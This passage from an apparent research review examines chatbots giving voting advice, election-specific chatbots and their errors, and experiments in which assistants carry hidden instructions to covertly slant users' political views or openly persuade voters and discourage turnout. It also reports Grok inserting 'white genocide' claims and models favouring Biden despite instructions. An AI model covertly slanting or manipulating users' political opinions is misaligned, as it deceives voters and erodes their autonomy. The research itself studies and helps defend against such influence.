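The gain was larger for people who know or care less about politics. With party choice and other characteristics held constant, the predicted gain was 43% higher for voters with the least political interest than for those with the most, and 32% higher for those with the least formal education than for those with the most. But congruence missed did not vary significantly with interest or education. Gemini's advice was therefore about equally accurate across these groups, and less interested voters gained more because their own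 votes had been further from their stated views.

### Better matches, but too many for the AfD

Advice can be good for most individuals and still be skewed overall. As described earlier, the AfD received 29% of recommendations, compared with 19% under the proximity model (20% in the study's conclusion), a difference of roughly 600 people in this sample. Just under 15% of respondents said they had voted for the party. Gemini recommended Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% under the proximity model, and hardly ever recommended the BSW.

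Some respondents may not have wanted to admit voting for the AfD, which would make the reported AfD vote too low. This would not affect the gap between Gemini and the proximity model, because neither used the reported votes.

When the researchers repeated the whole test, Gemini named the same party for 85% of respondents, so about one voter in seven would have received different advice. Each party's share of the recommendations was almost identical, however, so the skew persisted. Because the errors mostly favoured the same party, they would cancel out less across the electorate than random errors would.

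The largest gains were among people who had voted for the two parties that Gemini neglected. Die Linke voters gained about 9.5 points more than CDU/CSU voters, and BSW voters gained 10.1 points more. Many of them may have misjudged which party was closest to their views, or they may have voted for reasons that the survey's three issues don't cover. For example, someone who chose Die Linke because of rents would count as better off with the Social Democrats if that party was closer to their views on taxes, immigration and climate.

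### What the German test leaves out

The comparison with actual votes favours Gemini because people vote for many reasons, while the score counts only the three issues that Gemini was given. A short program that applied the proximity formula could never score worse than the actual vote, because it would always pick the highest-scoring party. The agreement of nearly 70% with the proximity model is therefore better evidence of Gemini's ability than the gain over people's own choices. Atkinson and Saproza present the gain only as an initial test and say it does not mean that all these voters would have benefited.

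Policy agreement is an incomplete measure of a good vote, partly because it doesn't reflect whether a party can win seats. German parties normally need 5% of the vote to enter parliament, and the liberal FDP and the BSW both fell short in 2025. Gemini recommended the FDP more often than people had voted for it, so some voters who followed its advice could have chosen a party that was closer to their views but won no seats.

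The conversation was also unrealistic, because Gemini had to advise 20 people at a time, naming one party for each without explanation. It might do better if it could ask a question before answering. But the survey had already turned opinions into numbers, and few people describe their views as "8 out of 11 on immigration, importance 4". This matters most for voters with little interest in politics, who gained most in the test but may find it hardest to explain what they want.

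Gemini may have received the answers to the survey's tax question on the wrong scale. The question ran from lower taxes at 1 to more social services at 11, while the prompt described the scale the other way round. Atkinson and Saproza reversed the answers to fit the experts' scale, but they do not say whether they did this before sending the files to Gemini. If they sent the original answers, Gemini would have treated supporters of a larger welfare state as supporters of tax cuts. That could help explain why it so rarely named Die Linke and the BSW, which are both on the economic left. The high agreement with the proximity model makes this error less likely, but a repeat of the test should rule it out.

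The study covers only one model in one country. It excludes about 1,300 survey respondents who did not report voting, because there was no vote to compare the chatbot's advice with, although some of them might have found a chatbot useful. The researchers want others to repeat the test with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and with more information about each voter.

### Chatbots built for elections

A developer can address some of these weaknesses by building a chatbot specifically for an election. The best-known German example is wahl.chat, which a team of five students, including a doctoral candidate at Cambridge, launched about a month before the 2025 federal election. According to TUM's *Wahl.chat*, it uses OpenAI's GPT-4o together with the parties' election programmes. When a user asks about education, for instance, the software finds relevant passages in the programmes and adds them to the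 text the model uses to produce its answer, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Each answer links to its sources.

In an interview with Euronews (2025), the developer Michel Schimpf said the idea for the chatbot came from lunchtime conversations about politics. Schimpf later told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the chatbot attributes claims to a party instead of presenting them as facts, and that it tells users when a programme does not answer their question.

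*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* compared wahl.chat's account of five parties' positions with the parties' own answers to the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements. The chatbot was asked each question in two wordings. Its answer differed from the party's in 25% of cases and was the direct opposite in 5.5%. For example, the FDP had agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.chat said the party might oppose this, a guess based on related passages about its support for climate-friendly heating and carbon trading. Wahl.chat also said the AfD opposed facial recognition at railway stations when asked in one wording and supported it when asked in the other.

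Most of the differences were milder, with "neutral" on one side and a clear position on the other. Some may not be errors, since a party can answer a Wahl-O-Mat question that its programme doesn't mention. But the differences could affect a recommendation. If a voter agreed with a party on all 38 statements, a Wahl-O-Mat score calculated from wahl.chat's answers would be about 85% on average instead of 100%, and a party with similar positions could then rank higher.

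WAHLWEISE, a similar tool that used Meta's Llama model, did much worse. Its answers differed from the parties' own in more than half of cases, although its website promised users they could be sure of voting for the party that truly represented them. Simple manipulative prompts also led it to invent ties between parties and right-wing extremists. A chatbot with access to election programmes can still be inaccurate, because the software has to find the right passage and the model has to interpret it.

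A stricter chatbot could refuse to answer when it has too little evidence. The developers of Electify, which covered the 2024 European election, found that accuracy and refusals rose together, according to PyCon DE's *Electify*. They also let users hide the party names until they had read summaries of the positions. This could help people judge a policy without first reacting to the party, though it wouldn't correct an inaccurate summary.

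*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, a Saarland University study, examined what 331 people in Germany thought of a GPT-4o chatbot they used in the week before the 2024 European election. They could first ask it anything about the election. It then took them through ten policy statements, explained how their answers compared with the positions of parties they had selected, and ranked those parties. The typical session lasted ten minutes, and 39% of participants reached the end of the ten statements.

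Participants without a university degree had about twice the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge as those with a master's degree or higher. Most participants (88%) had used the Wahl-O-Mat before, but several interviewees preferred the chatbot because it gave short answers and explained unfamiliar terms. One compared the Wahl-O-Mat's results to "a wall of text". Another said the chatbot had not changed their opinion but had helped them categorise the parties.

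These answers show that people liked the chatbot, but not that they learned from it. The study had no comparison group or knowledge test, and the researchers did not check whether the rankings matched the voters' views. They also gave the model no election programmes, so it relied on its training data. Participants leaned left, and those further to the right were more likely to find the chatbot biased. Nearly all the interviewees wanted to see sources.

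### Answers written by people

Naomi Kamoen and Christine Liebrecht of Tilburg University took a more cautious approach by adding a chatbot to a traditional voting tool, which still calculated users' match with the parties. According to van Veggel and colleagues, users could click on prepared questions or type their own, and the software matched each typed question to an answer the researchers had written in advance. In experiments, people who used this combination scored higher on political knowledge than people who used a voting tool with no extra information.

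Such a chatbot cannot invent a party's position, although it may misunderstand a question and show the wrong answer. Its main drawback is the amount of work involved. A tool with 30 statements needs 90 texts just to explain the difficult words, the current policy and the main arguments for each one. The chatbot also cannot answer questions its makers did not expect.

Van Veggel and colleagues propose a compromise in which a language model drafts the explanations from party programmes and people check them before voters see them. They interviewed local politicians and council registrars in two Dutch municipalities. Most accepted some use of AI as long as the information was accurate, neutral and clearly sourced. About half of the politicians also said the makers should summarise the parties' arguments without judging how good they are.

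The voting tool keus.nl lacked that check. Mark Keus, an IT specialist, built it on Anthropic's Claude for the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026. It recommended parties from Elburg to voters in Tilburg, about 100 kilometres away, and Keus said that every correction produced new mistakes. The tool had 70,766 uses before he took it offline, according to Particle.news' *AI Voting Tool Keus.nl Pulled Offline After Errors Trigger Political Scrutiny*, a news aggregator's summary that relies on Keus's own count.

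Particle.news' *Dutch Municipalities Warn Over AI Voting Tool's Errors, Promote Official Guides* lists more errors. In Heerde, the tool showed a joint D66/GroenLinks list that did not exist. In Arnhem, it listed GroenLinks and PvdA separately although they were running together, and included the PVV, which was not standing. Keus had switched off the source notes because they were often wrong, so users could no longer see the clearest sign that the tool was unreliable.

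In written answers to parliament, published in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (2026), the Dutch interior minister, Pieter Heerma, concluded from the case that such tools remain unreliable even with very strict instructions. But many of the reported errors concerned which parties were standing and where. A developer can store that information from the official candidate lists in an ordinary database, so the model does not have to supply it. This would have kept parties from Elburg out of the results in Tilburg, but it would not have corrected mistakes about the parties' policies.

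### Do voters learn more from a chatbot?

A chatbot could also help voters by informing them and leaving them to choose a party. In the largest test of this, from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 1,147 British adults to research two of four political topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. The four topics were climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Before and after their research, participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about all four, so the topics they had not researched served as a comparison.

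People who used a chatbot and people who used a search engine both came to believe the true statements a little more and the false ones a little less. In the researchers' statistical model, researching a topic had an effect of 0.26 on how well people separated true from false, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that effect by only 0.02. Chatbot users finished slightly faster, taking 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8.

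The trial found no difference between chatbots and search, but it did not prove that they are equally good. The plausible range for the difference was −0.09 to 0.13, wider than the range of −0.05 to 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The data are still consistent with chatbots having an advantage half as large as the whole effect of doing research, or a smaller disadvantage.

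AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots' influence on elections may be somewhat exaggerated. The trial supports this for facts about well-known policy issues, at least in short sessions with the models of that time. It did not test whether people learned the parties' positions, which they need to know to choose a party and which chatbots often got wrong in the audits.

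American results are similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey had people look up crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but not substantially more than Google users.

A chatbot may have a bigger advantage when the alternative is a long official document. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher studied 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 referendums on the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties. Half received the relevant pages of the official voter guide, and half received a chatbot that drew on the same text. Chatbot users did 18% better on detailed questions and answered them 10% faster. They were also about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. The chatbot made no difference to accuracy on basic questions, which the first lines of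 the guide answered.

Participants had the guide or the chatbot available during this quiz, so their scores partly reflect how easily they could look things up. A week later they took a similar quiz without either, and the two groups did equally well. Chatbot users had been 73% more likely to explore other referendums when offered the chance. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on whether people voted or which side they took, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small one.

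## Do people's views shift when an assistant is quietly slanted?

A chatbot can inform voters and still nudge them towards one side. Its political slant can come from training or from a hidden instruction added by a company. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recall that in May 2025 xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were hard to miss, but a *covert slant*, one that users have not asked for and do not know about, can be much subtler.

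Researchers have tested covert slant in writing suggestions, short texts and conversations, and over eight weeks of everyday use. People's views moved somewhat towards the assistant's side in most of the short experiments, but hardly moved in the eight-week test.

Several of these studies report results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would typically move someone from the middle of a group past about 8% of the others.

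### Slanted writing suggestions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which 1,506 Americans were asked to reply to a post on a mock discussion page about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word with the tab key. Before sending each person's text to the model, the software added a hidden instruction. For one group, the instruction was to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other, why it is bad.

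People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Opinions also differed in a survey after the task, where 45% of people with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. This was a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 the other way.

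On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, so most were not simply accepting its text to finish sooner. Few noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with it thought the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

The researchers did not ask for people's opinions before the task, so they could not track how each person changed. But they assigned people to groups at random, and both assisted groups used the same tool, so the gap between those two groups must come from the slant. The task took about six minutes, and the result shows only an immediate effect.

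Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published two further experiments in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone, a second received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions.

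On a five-point scale, people who saw the slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information cannot fully explain the shift. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words moved towards the model's side.

Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers asked its 1,097 participants for their opinions. Each participant then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with GPT-4 supplying the slanted suggestions. The opinions of people who received these suggestions moved towards the model's side, while those of the control group did not. The researchers warned some people beforehand that the tool was biased and told others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced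 the shift.

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, they may infer their opinion from their own text, or the model's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments did not test these explanations. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people's writing leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence rather than drifting there gradually, which counts against the idea that good arguments convinced them as they built up.

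### Slanted history summaries

Voters also read chatbot text without writing anything themselves. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, with 1,912 people who resembled the American population in age, education and similar traits. Each person read two short summaries of historical events. One was about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was about student protests in 1968 that led American universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

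Some people read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher, as someone with liberal opinions, or as someone with conservative opinions. All the AI summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing and emphasis. Afterwards, people answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

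| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.13 more conservative |

The liberal version moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts. The conservative version reliably moved only readers who were already conservative.

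The result for the version without a political instruction matters most for everyday use, but it is the least certain. The difference from Wikipedia was a tenth of a point, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. The result also depends on treating Wikipedia as neutral. If Wikipedia's summaries leaned slightly to the right, a balanced text would look liberal beside them. The gap between the two deliberately slanted versions does not depend on Wikipedia, and it shows that framing alone can affect opinions when every fact is correct.

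The researchers chose events that few people know much about. Daniel Karell says in Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the study would probably have found no effect if it had used the attacks of 11 September 2001, because people already hold firm views about them.

### Slanted conversations

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to a liberal, a conservative or a neutral version of GPT-3.5. To create the slant, the software put hidden text before every message, with a political identity for the model and instructions for treating the topic. The researchers checked the three versions with a political questionnaire. The neutral one refused to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative one on 6% and the liberal one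 on none.

In the first task, people gave their opinion on two little-known topics, asked the chatbot about them and gave their opinion again. One was a topic liberals usually support, either multifamily housing or the Lacey Act, a 1900 wildlife protection law. The other was a topic conservatives usually support, either covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, or a foreign policy in which a country acts alone. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine, and about 81% of first questions were "What is" followed by the topic.

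On the topics that conservatives support, Democrats who talked to the conservative version had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger move in the conservative direction, compared with those who talked to the neutral one. The liberal version moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction. On the topics that liberals support, the conservative version roughly quadrupled the odds of a conservative move in both parties.

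The liberal version had no further effect on those topics, because the neutral version had already moved supporters of both parties in a liberal direction. A chatbot that refuses to take sides in a questionnaire can therefore still change opinions when it explains an unfamiliar policy.

In the second task, people divided a city's remaining budget among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They proposed a split, received the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and made a final decision. Nearly half of them asked for the chatbot's opinion.

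| Change in share of the budget (percentage points) | Democrats with the conservative version | Republicans with the liberal version |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In both cases, people moved about 8% of the budget from their own party's usual priorities to the other party's. The slanted versions used the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things. The conservative version, for example, talked more about safety and security. The results show that people will change a decision about an invented city on a slanted chatbot's advice, but not that their political beliefs changed to the same degree. The researchers also measured everything immediately.

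*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 935 registered American voters, run while Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected presidential candidates. Of these voters, 695 exchanged five rounds of messages about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, and the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts without a chatbot. The researchers instructed the models to discuss the policies but not to persuade anyone, but all three spoke more favourably of Biden, even to Trump supporters.

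People divided 100 points between the candidates, according to their leaning, before and after the conversation. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Relative to the control group, the increase was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. Voters who had been exactly neutral moved 4.2 points toward Biden and Trump supporters moved 2.5, while Biden supporters, who already gave him 93, did not change.

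In the study's better-known result, Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. That figure makes the effect look larger because it counts everyone who was not exactly neutral as a full vote, so someone who went from 50 to 51 points for Biden added a whole vote to the lead. About a quarter of the neutral voters moved to Biden's side, but the study did not track whether or how they voted.

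It is also unclear whether the models' lean caused the change. GPT-4 Turbo was the least favourable to Biden of the three, but it had the largest effect relative to the control group. Some Trump supporters reacted against a model they found obviously left-wing, while others said they had listened because the model seemed fair. An experiment would need to give the same model different leans to separate the effects of lean from ordinary learning about the candidates.

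In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) found a similar shift on policy issues. Voters who discussed an issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people encountered the slant because the researchers had given them a task on the subject. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to join, and 4,423 enrolled.

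After about four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, from 5 August to 28 September 2026, 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. Another 1,106 had the same assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 had the ordinary assistant too, but at the end they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

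The assistant had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes or automation and add one or two sentences for or against a basic income. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. The researchers picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday questions.

At the end, people with the slanted assistant were 0.034 standard deviations closer to its side than people in the other two groups, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

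To express these results as votes, the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes and every other answer as a no. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 1 percentage point (uncertainty range −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect could be zero. One open conversation shifted it by 21 points (range 17 to 25).

The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because the researchers measured its effect as soon as it ended. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it when the covert effect turned out to be so small. Nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

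The covert argument was weak partly because few conversations gave the assistant a chance to make it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

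Even this mild slant was slightly noticeable. People with the slanted assistant gave it higher ratings for being biased and trying to persuade them than those with the ordinary one did, by about 0.12 to 0.13 points on five-point scales. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages. In the open conversation, the difference on both questions was about ten times as large. A company that told its assistant to argue more forcefully might change more minds, but more users would notice.

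The study's payments, suggested topics and choice of an issue without strong party loyalties probably made persuasion easier than usual. Persuasion may also have been harder in some ways, because the consent form told participants they might see persuasive material and the instruction was deliberately restrained. A company could also build a slant into a model through further training, which the study did not test.

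### Why one session can move people more than eight weeks

The figures from Velez and colleagues allow a rough breakdown of the gap between 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations:

**0.36 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.036**

The first reduction reflects how little the assistant said. Its remarks about basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. Among people who had talked about a suitable subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the covert argument was 0.14, or about 40% of 0.36.

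The second reduction probably occurs because the effect fades over time. Across everyone who had received the argument at any time in the eight weeks, the estimate was 0.068, about half as large. The last reduction occurs because the hidden instruction raised the share of people who received the argument by only about 50 percentage points. This breakdown is only approximate, because people who discussed money just before the survey may differ from the rest in other ways.

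More frequent exposure did not seem to shift people's views further. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most opportunities to make its covert argument. The top third had an average of 1.87 conversations containing the argument, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views shifted no more. Both averages are low, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of dozens of such conversations.

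In July, before the longer main study, Velez and colleagues ran a test on the same service. They gave some participants an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and others an assistant that gave both sides. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, so it had many chances to bring up its arguments. The views of people with the slanted assistant shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, close to what Jakesch and colleagues had found with writing suggestions on the same subject.

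Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and it then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for the following weeks. About nine weeks after the slant ended, it had fallen to 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance. A covert slant could therefore shift the views of the same people on the same service when they actually discussed the subject, but most of the effect was temporary.

| Source | How people met the slant | People in the study | Shift towards the slant | When measured |
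|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Writing suggestions | 1,506 | 0.19 to 0.22 standard deviations | After the task |
| Dolan | Writing suggestions, first experiment | 1,485 | Nearly 0.5 on a five-point scale | After the task |
| Shu and colleagues | Two deliberately slanted summaries | 1,912 | 0.13 to 0.28 standard deviations | After reading |
| Fisher and colleagues | Conversation about a city budget | 299 | About 8% of the budget, when the slant opposed the user's party | After the conversation |
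| Potter and colleagues | Conversation about Biden and Trump | 935 | 1.5 to 2.3 points out of 100 | After the conversation |
| Velez and colleagues | Paid conversations about social media | 4,423 | 0.17 standard deviations, then 0.03 | During the test, then about nine weeks after it |
| Velez and colleagues | Occasional remarks over eight weeks | 3,160 | 0.034 standard deviations | At the end of the eight weeks |

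The strength of the slant also varied. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 86% of full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. Fisher and colleagues told their models which position to favour on each topic. The history summaries with no political instruction had half the effect of those with a liberal one. Ordinary chatbots are probably closer to the weaker versions unless someone has deliberately changed them.

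Unfamiliar topics may explain why some short experiments found large effects. Few people have a settled opinion on covenant marriage or the Seattle strike, whereas most American voters in 2024 already had opinions of Biden and Trump, and those moved by only about two points. But settled opinions cannot explain the small effect over eight weeks, because the open conversation showed that people could also be persuaded about basic income.

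There is also no firm evidence that a strong opinion protects people from a covert slant. Velez and colleagues found that the effect of the hidden instruction did not depend on how strongly people had felt about basic income, but the effect was so small that any difference would have been hard to detect.

The short experiments are the better guide to the immediate effect on someone who asks a chatbot whom to vote for, because that question gives the chatbot an opportunity to express its slant, which the assistant in the eight-week study had to wait for. But conversations about elections are uncommon, and only 0.7% of conversations on the service during the eight weeks were about the 2026 midterms.

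### Which warnings work?

The evidence is mixed on whether people resist a chatbot's slant once they know about it. If they do, a simple notice could offer some protection. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, about 54% of people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, but the researchers found no sign that it influenced them less than those who didn't notice. The researchers caution that the groups may have been too small to show a difference.

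The idea that knowing about AI protects people comes from the same study. Participants said whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population. On the topics that conservatives support, Democrats who said they knew more had significantly different results, which the researchers took as a sign of resistance. The budget task showed only weak signs of the same pattern.

This evidence is thin because participants rated their own knowledge of AI, and only 49 Democrats claimed to know more than average. The researchers also describe AI knowledge as a control variable, which can show that knowledgeable people's views shifted differently overall, but not that the slant in particular affected them less. Aldahoul and Ibrahim found that familiarity with language models made no difference to how far people's views shifted.

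Telling people about a bias before a conversation has worked better. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. The experiment therefore tests a warning against a chatbot that openly takes a side.

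Beforehand, some people saw a blank screen. Some read that chatbots can be biased and that AI companies try to correct this. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources on the opposing party's side. A stronger version of that message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party.

Without a message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder warning about the opposing party and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings weakened persuasion by 23% and 28%. Both worked significantly better than the general notice about bias. The transcripts show that people who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, rather than losing interest.

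A warning can reduce a chatbot's influence without mentioning a party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 tried to change their minds on political issues. Some participants first read that a chatbot may be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. This warning cut persuasion roughly in half. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no further difference.

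Whether people suspect a motive seems to matter more than whether they know a machine wrote the text. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, Hedrih (2026) describes another experiment, in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. A label that named AI as the author did not make the messages less persuasive, although most people believed the label.

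Warnings most likely failed with writing suggestions because writing one's own argument is different from answering someone else's. In a conversation, a warned user can recognise a one-sided claim and object to it, as users did in the transcripts from DiGiuseppe and Robison. A writing suggestion appears in the middle of the user's own sentence. If people later infer their opinion from what they wrote, they have no one else's argument to resist, and their distrust of the tool may not extend to their own text.

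The wording may also have mattered. People told that a tool is biased might expect a few errors, whereas people told that a chatbot may try to manipulate them, or that it favours the other party, have a reason to argue. But the wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Naaman's team explicitly told people to be careful.

The experiment on writing suggestions may also have missed a modest benefit from warnings. If the researchers split the 1,097 people evenly between a control group, an unwarned group and two warned groups, each had about 275 members. Assuming that opinions varied by about one point on a five-point scale, the margin of error for comparing two groups would be roughly 0.17 points. A warning that cut a half-point shift by 28% would reduce it by only 0.14 points, which the comparison could easily miss. The researchers would probably have detected the effect of a warning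 that halved the shift.

Researchers could settle this by giving the same slant and the same warning to people who write with an assistant and people who talk to one. They would also need to test a chatbot that hides its slant, because both warnings that worked were about chatbots that argued openly. When the slant is hidden, a user who knows that some answers may be slanted still has to work out which ones.

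Warnings can also make people reject good information. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, ChatGPT defended the view of most economists, and 34% of people who saw no warning gave up their mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger warning. A politician who tells supporters that a chatbot is biased against them could therefore make them less receptive to its accurate answers as well as its slanted ones.

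## How far can a chatbot that argues openly move a vote?

A voter who asks a chatbot to recommend a party may well ask why it chose that one. Its answer will argue for that party, based on the issues the voter has just described. If the recommendation was wrong, as it often was in the audits, the voter is given reasons to support a party that doesn't match their views.

Researchers study this kind of argument by instructing a chatbot to persuade people and measuring their opinions before and after. In these experiments, a single conversation moved opinions on policies and less familiar candidates by several points on a 100-point scale, but moved preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump much less.

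### Elections in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump). They chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate, then wrote why it mattered and how they thought the two candidates differed on it.

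The software added these answers to the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot, which was based on GPT-4o and could search the web, then argued for Harris or Trump in three rounds of messages lasting about eight minutes. The researchers picked the side at random, so many people heard the case for the candidate they opposed.

The Canadian experiment took place in the week before the April 2025 election and the Polish one in the two weeks before the presidential election in May, according to Science in Poland. In Canada, the chatbots argued for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, or the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland for the liberal Rafał Trzaskowski or the right-wing Karol Nawrocki. The researchers used several models in both countries and found no significant difference in how persuasive the models were.

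| Country | People | Gap in candidate preference, 0 to 100 scale | Gain in intended vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 (range 2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

*The Canadian and Polish results are for chatbots that were free to use facts.*

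All these figures compare people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the other's, so each chatbot moved people only about half that far. In Canada, the chatbot for Carney moved people 4.6 points towards him, and the one for Poilievre moved people 5.2 points towards Poilievre. The experiments had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot about the candidates.

The American figure is an average across two camps that moved by different amounts. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

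In their published replies to the peer reviewers of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the researchers suggest that the American effect was small because people had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. A further experiment on a less familiar question fits this explanation. Just before the November 2024 vote, 501 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs with a chatbot. Among those without a strong opinion, support was 22.7 points higher after a conversation with a chatbot that argued for the measure than after one with a chatbot that argued against it.

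Conversations about policy persuaded people more than conversations about character. In the American experiment, the gap between the two groups was about 3.8 points when they discussed a policy and 2 points when they discussed a quality such as integrity. People who ask chatbots about elections mostly want to know candidates' positions, so the policy result is more relevant to voting advice.

Lin and colleagues also tried to influence turnout. Each American chatbot encouraged its own candidate's supporters to vote and tried to discourage the other side's. The encouragement raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points, mostly among those who had not already said they were certain to vote. The discouragement had no measurable effect. In Canada, the chatbots did not significantly raise supporters' likelihood of voting, and in Poland only the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot did.

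### What remains after a month

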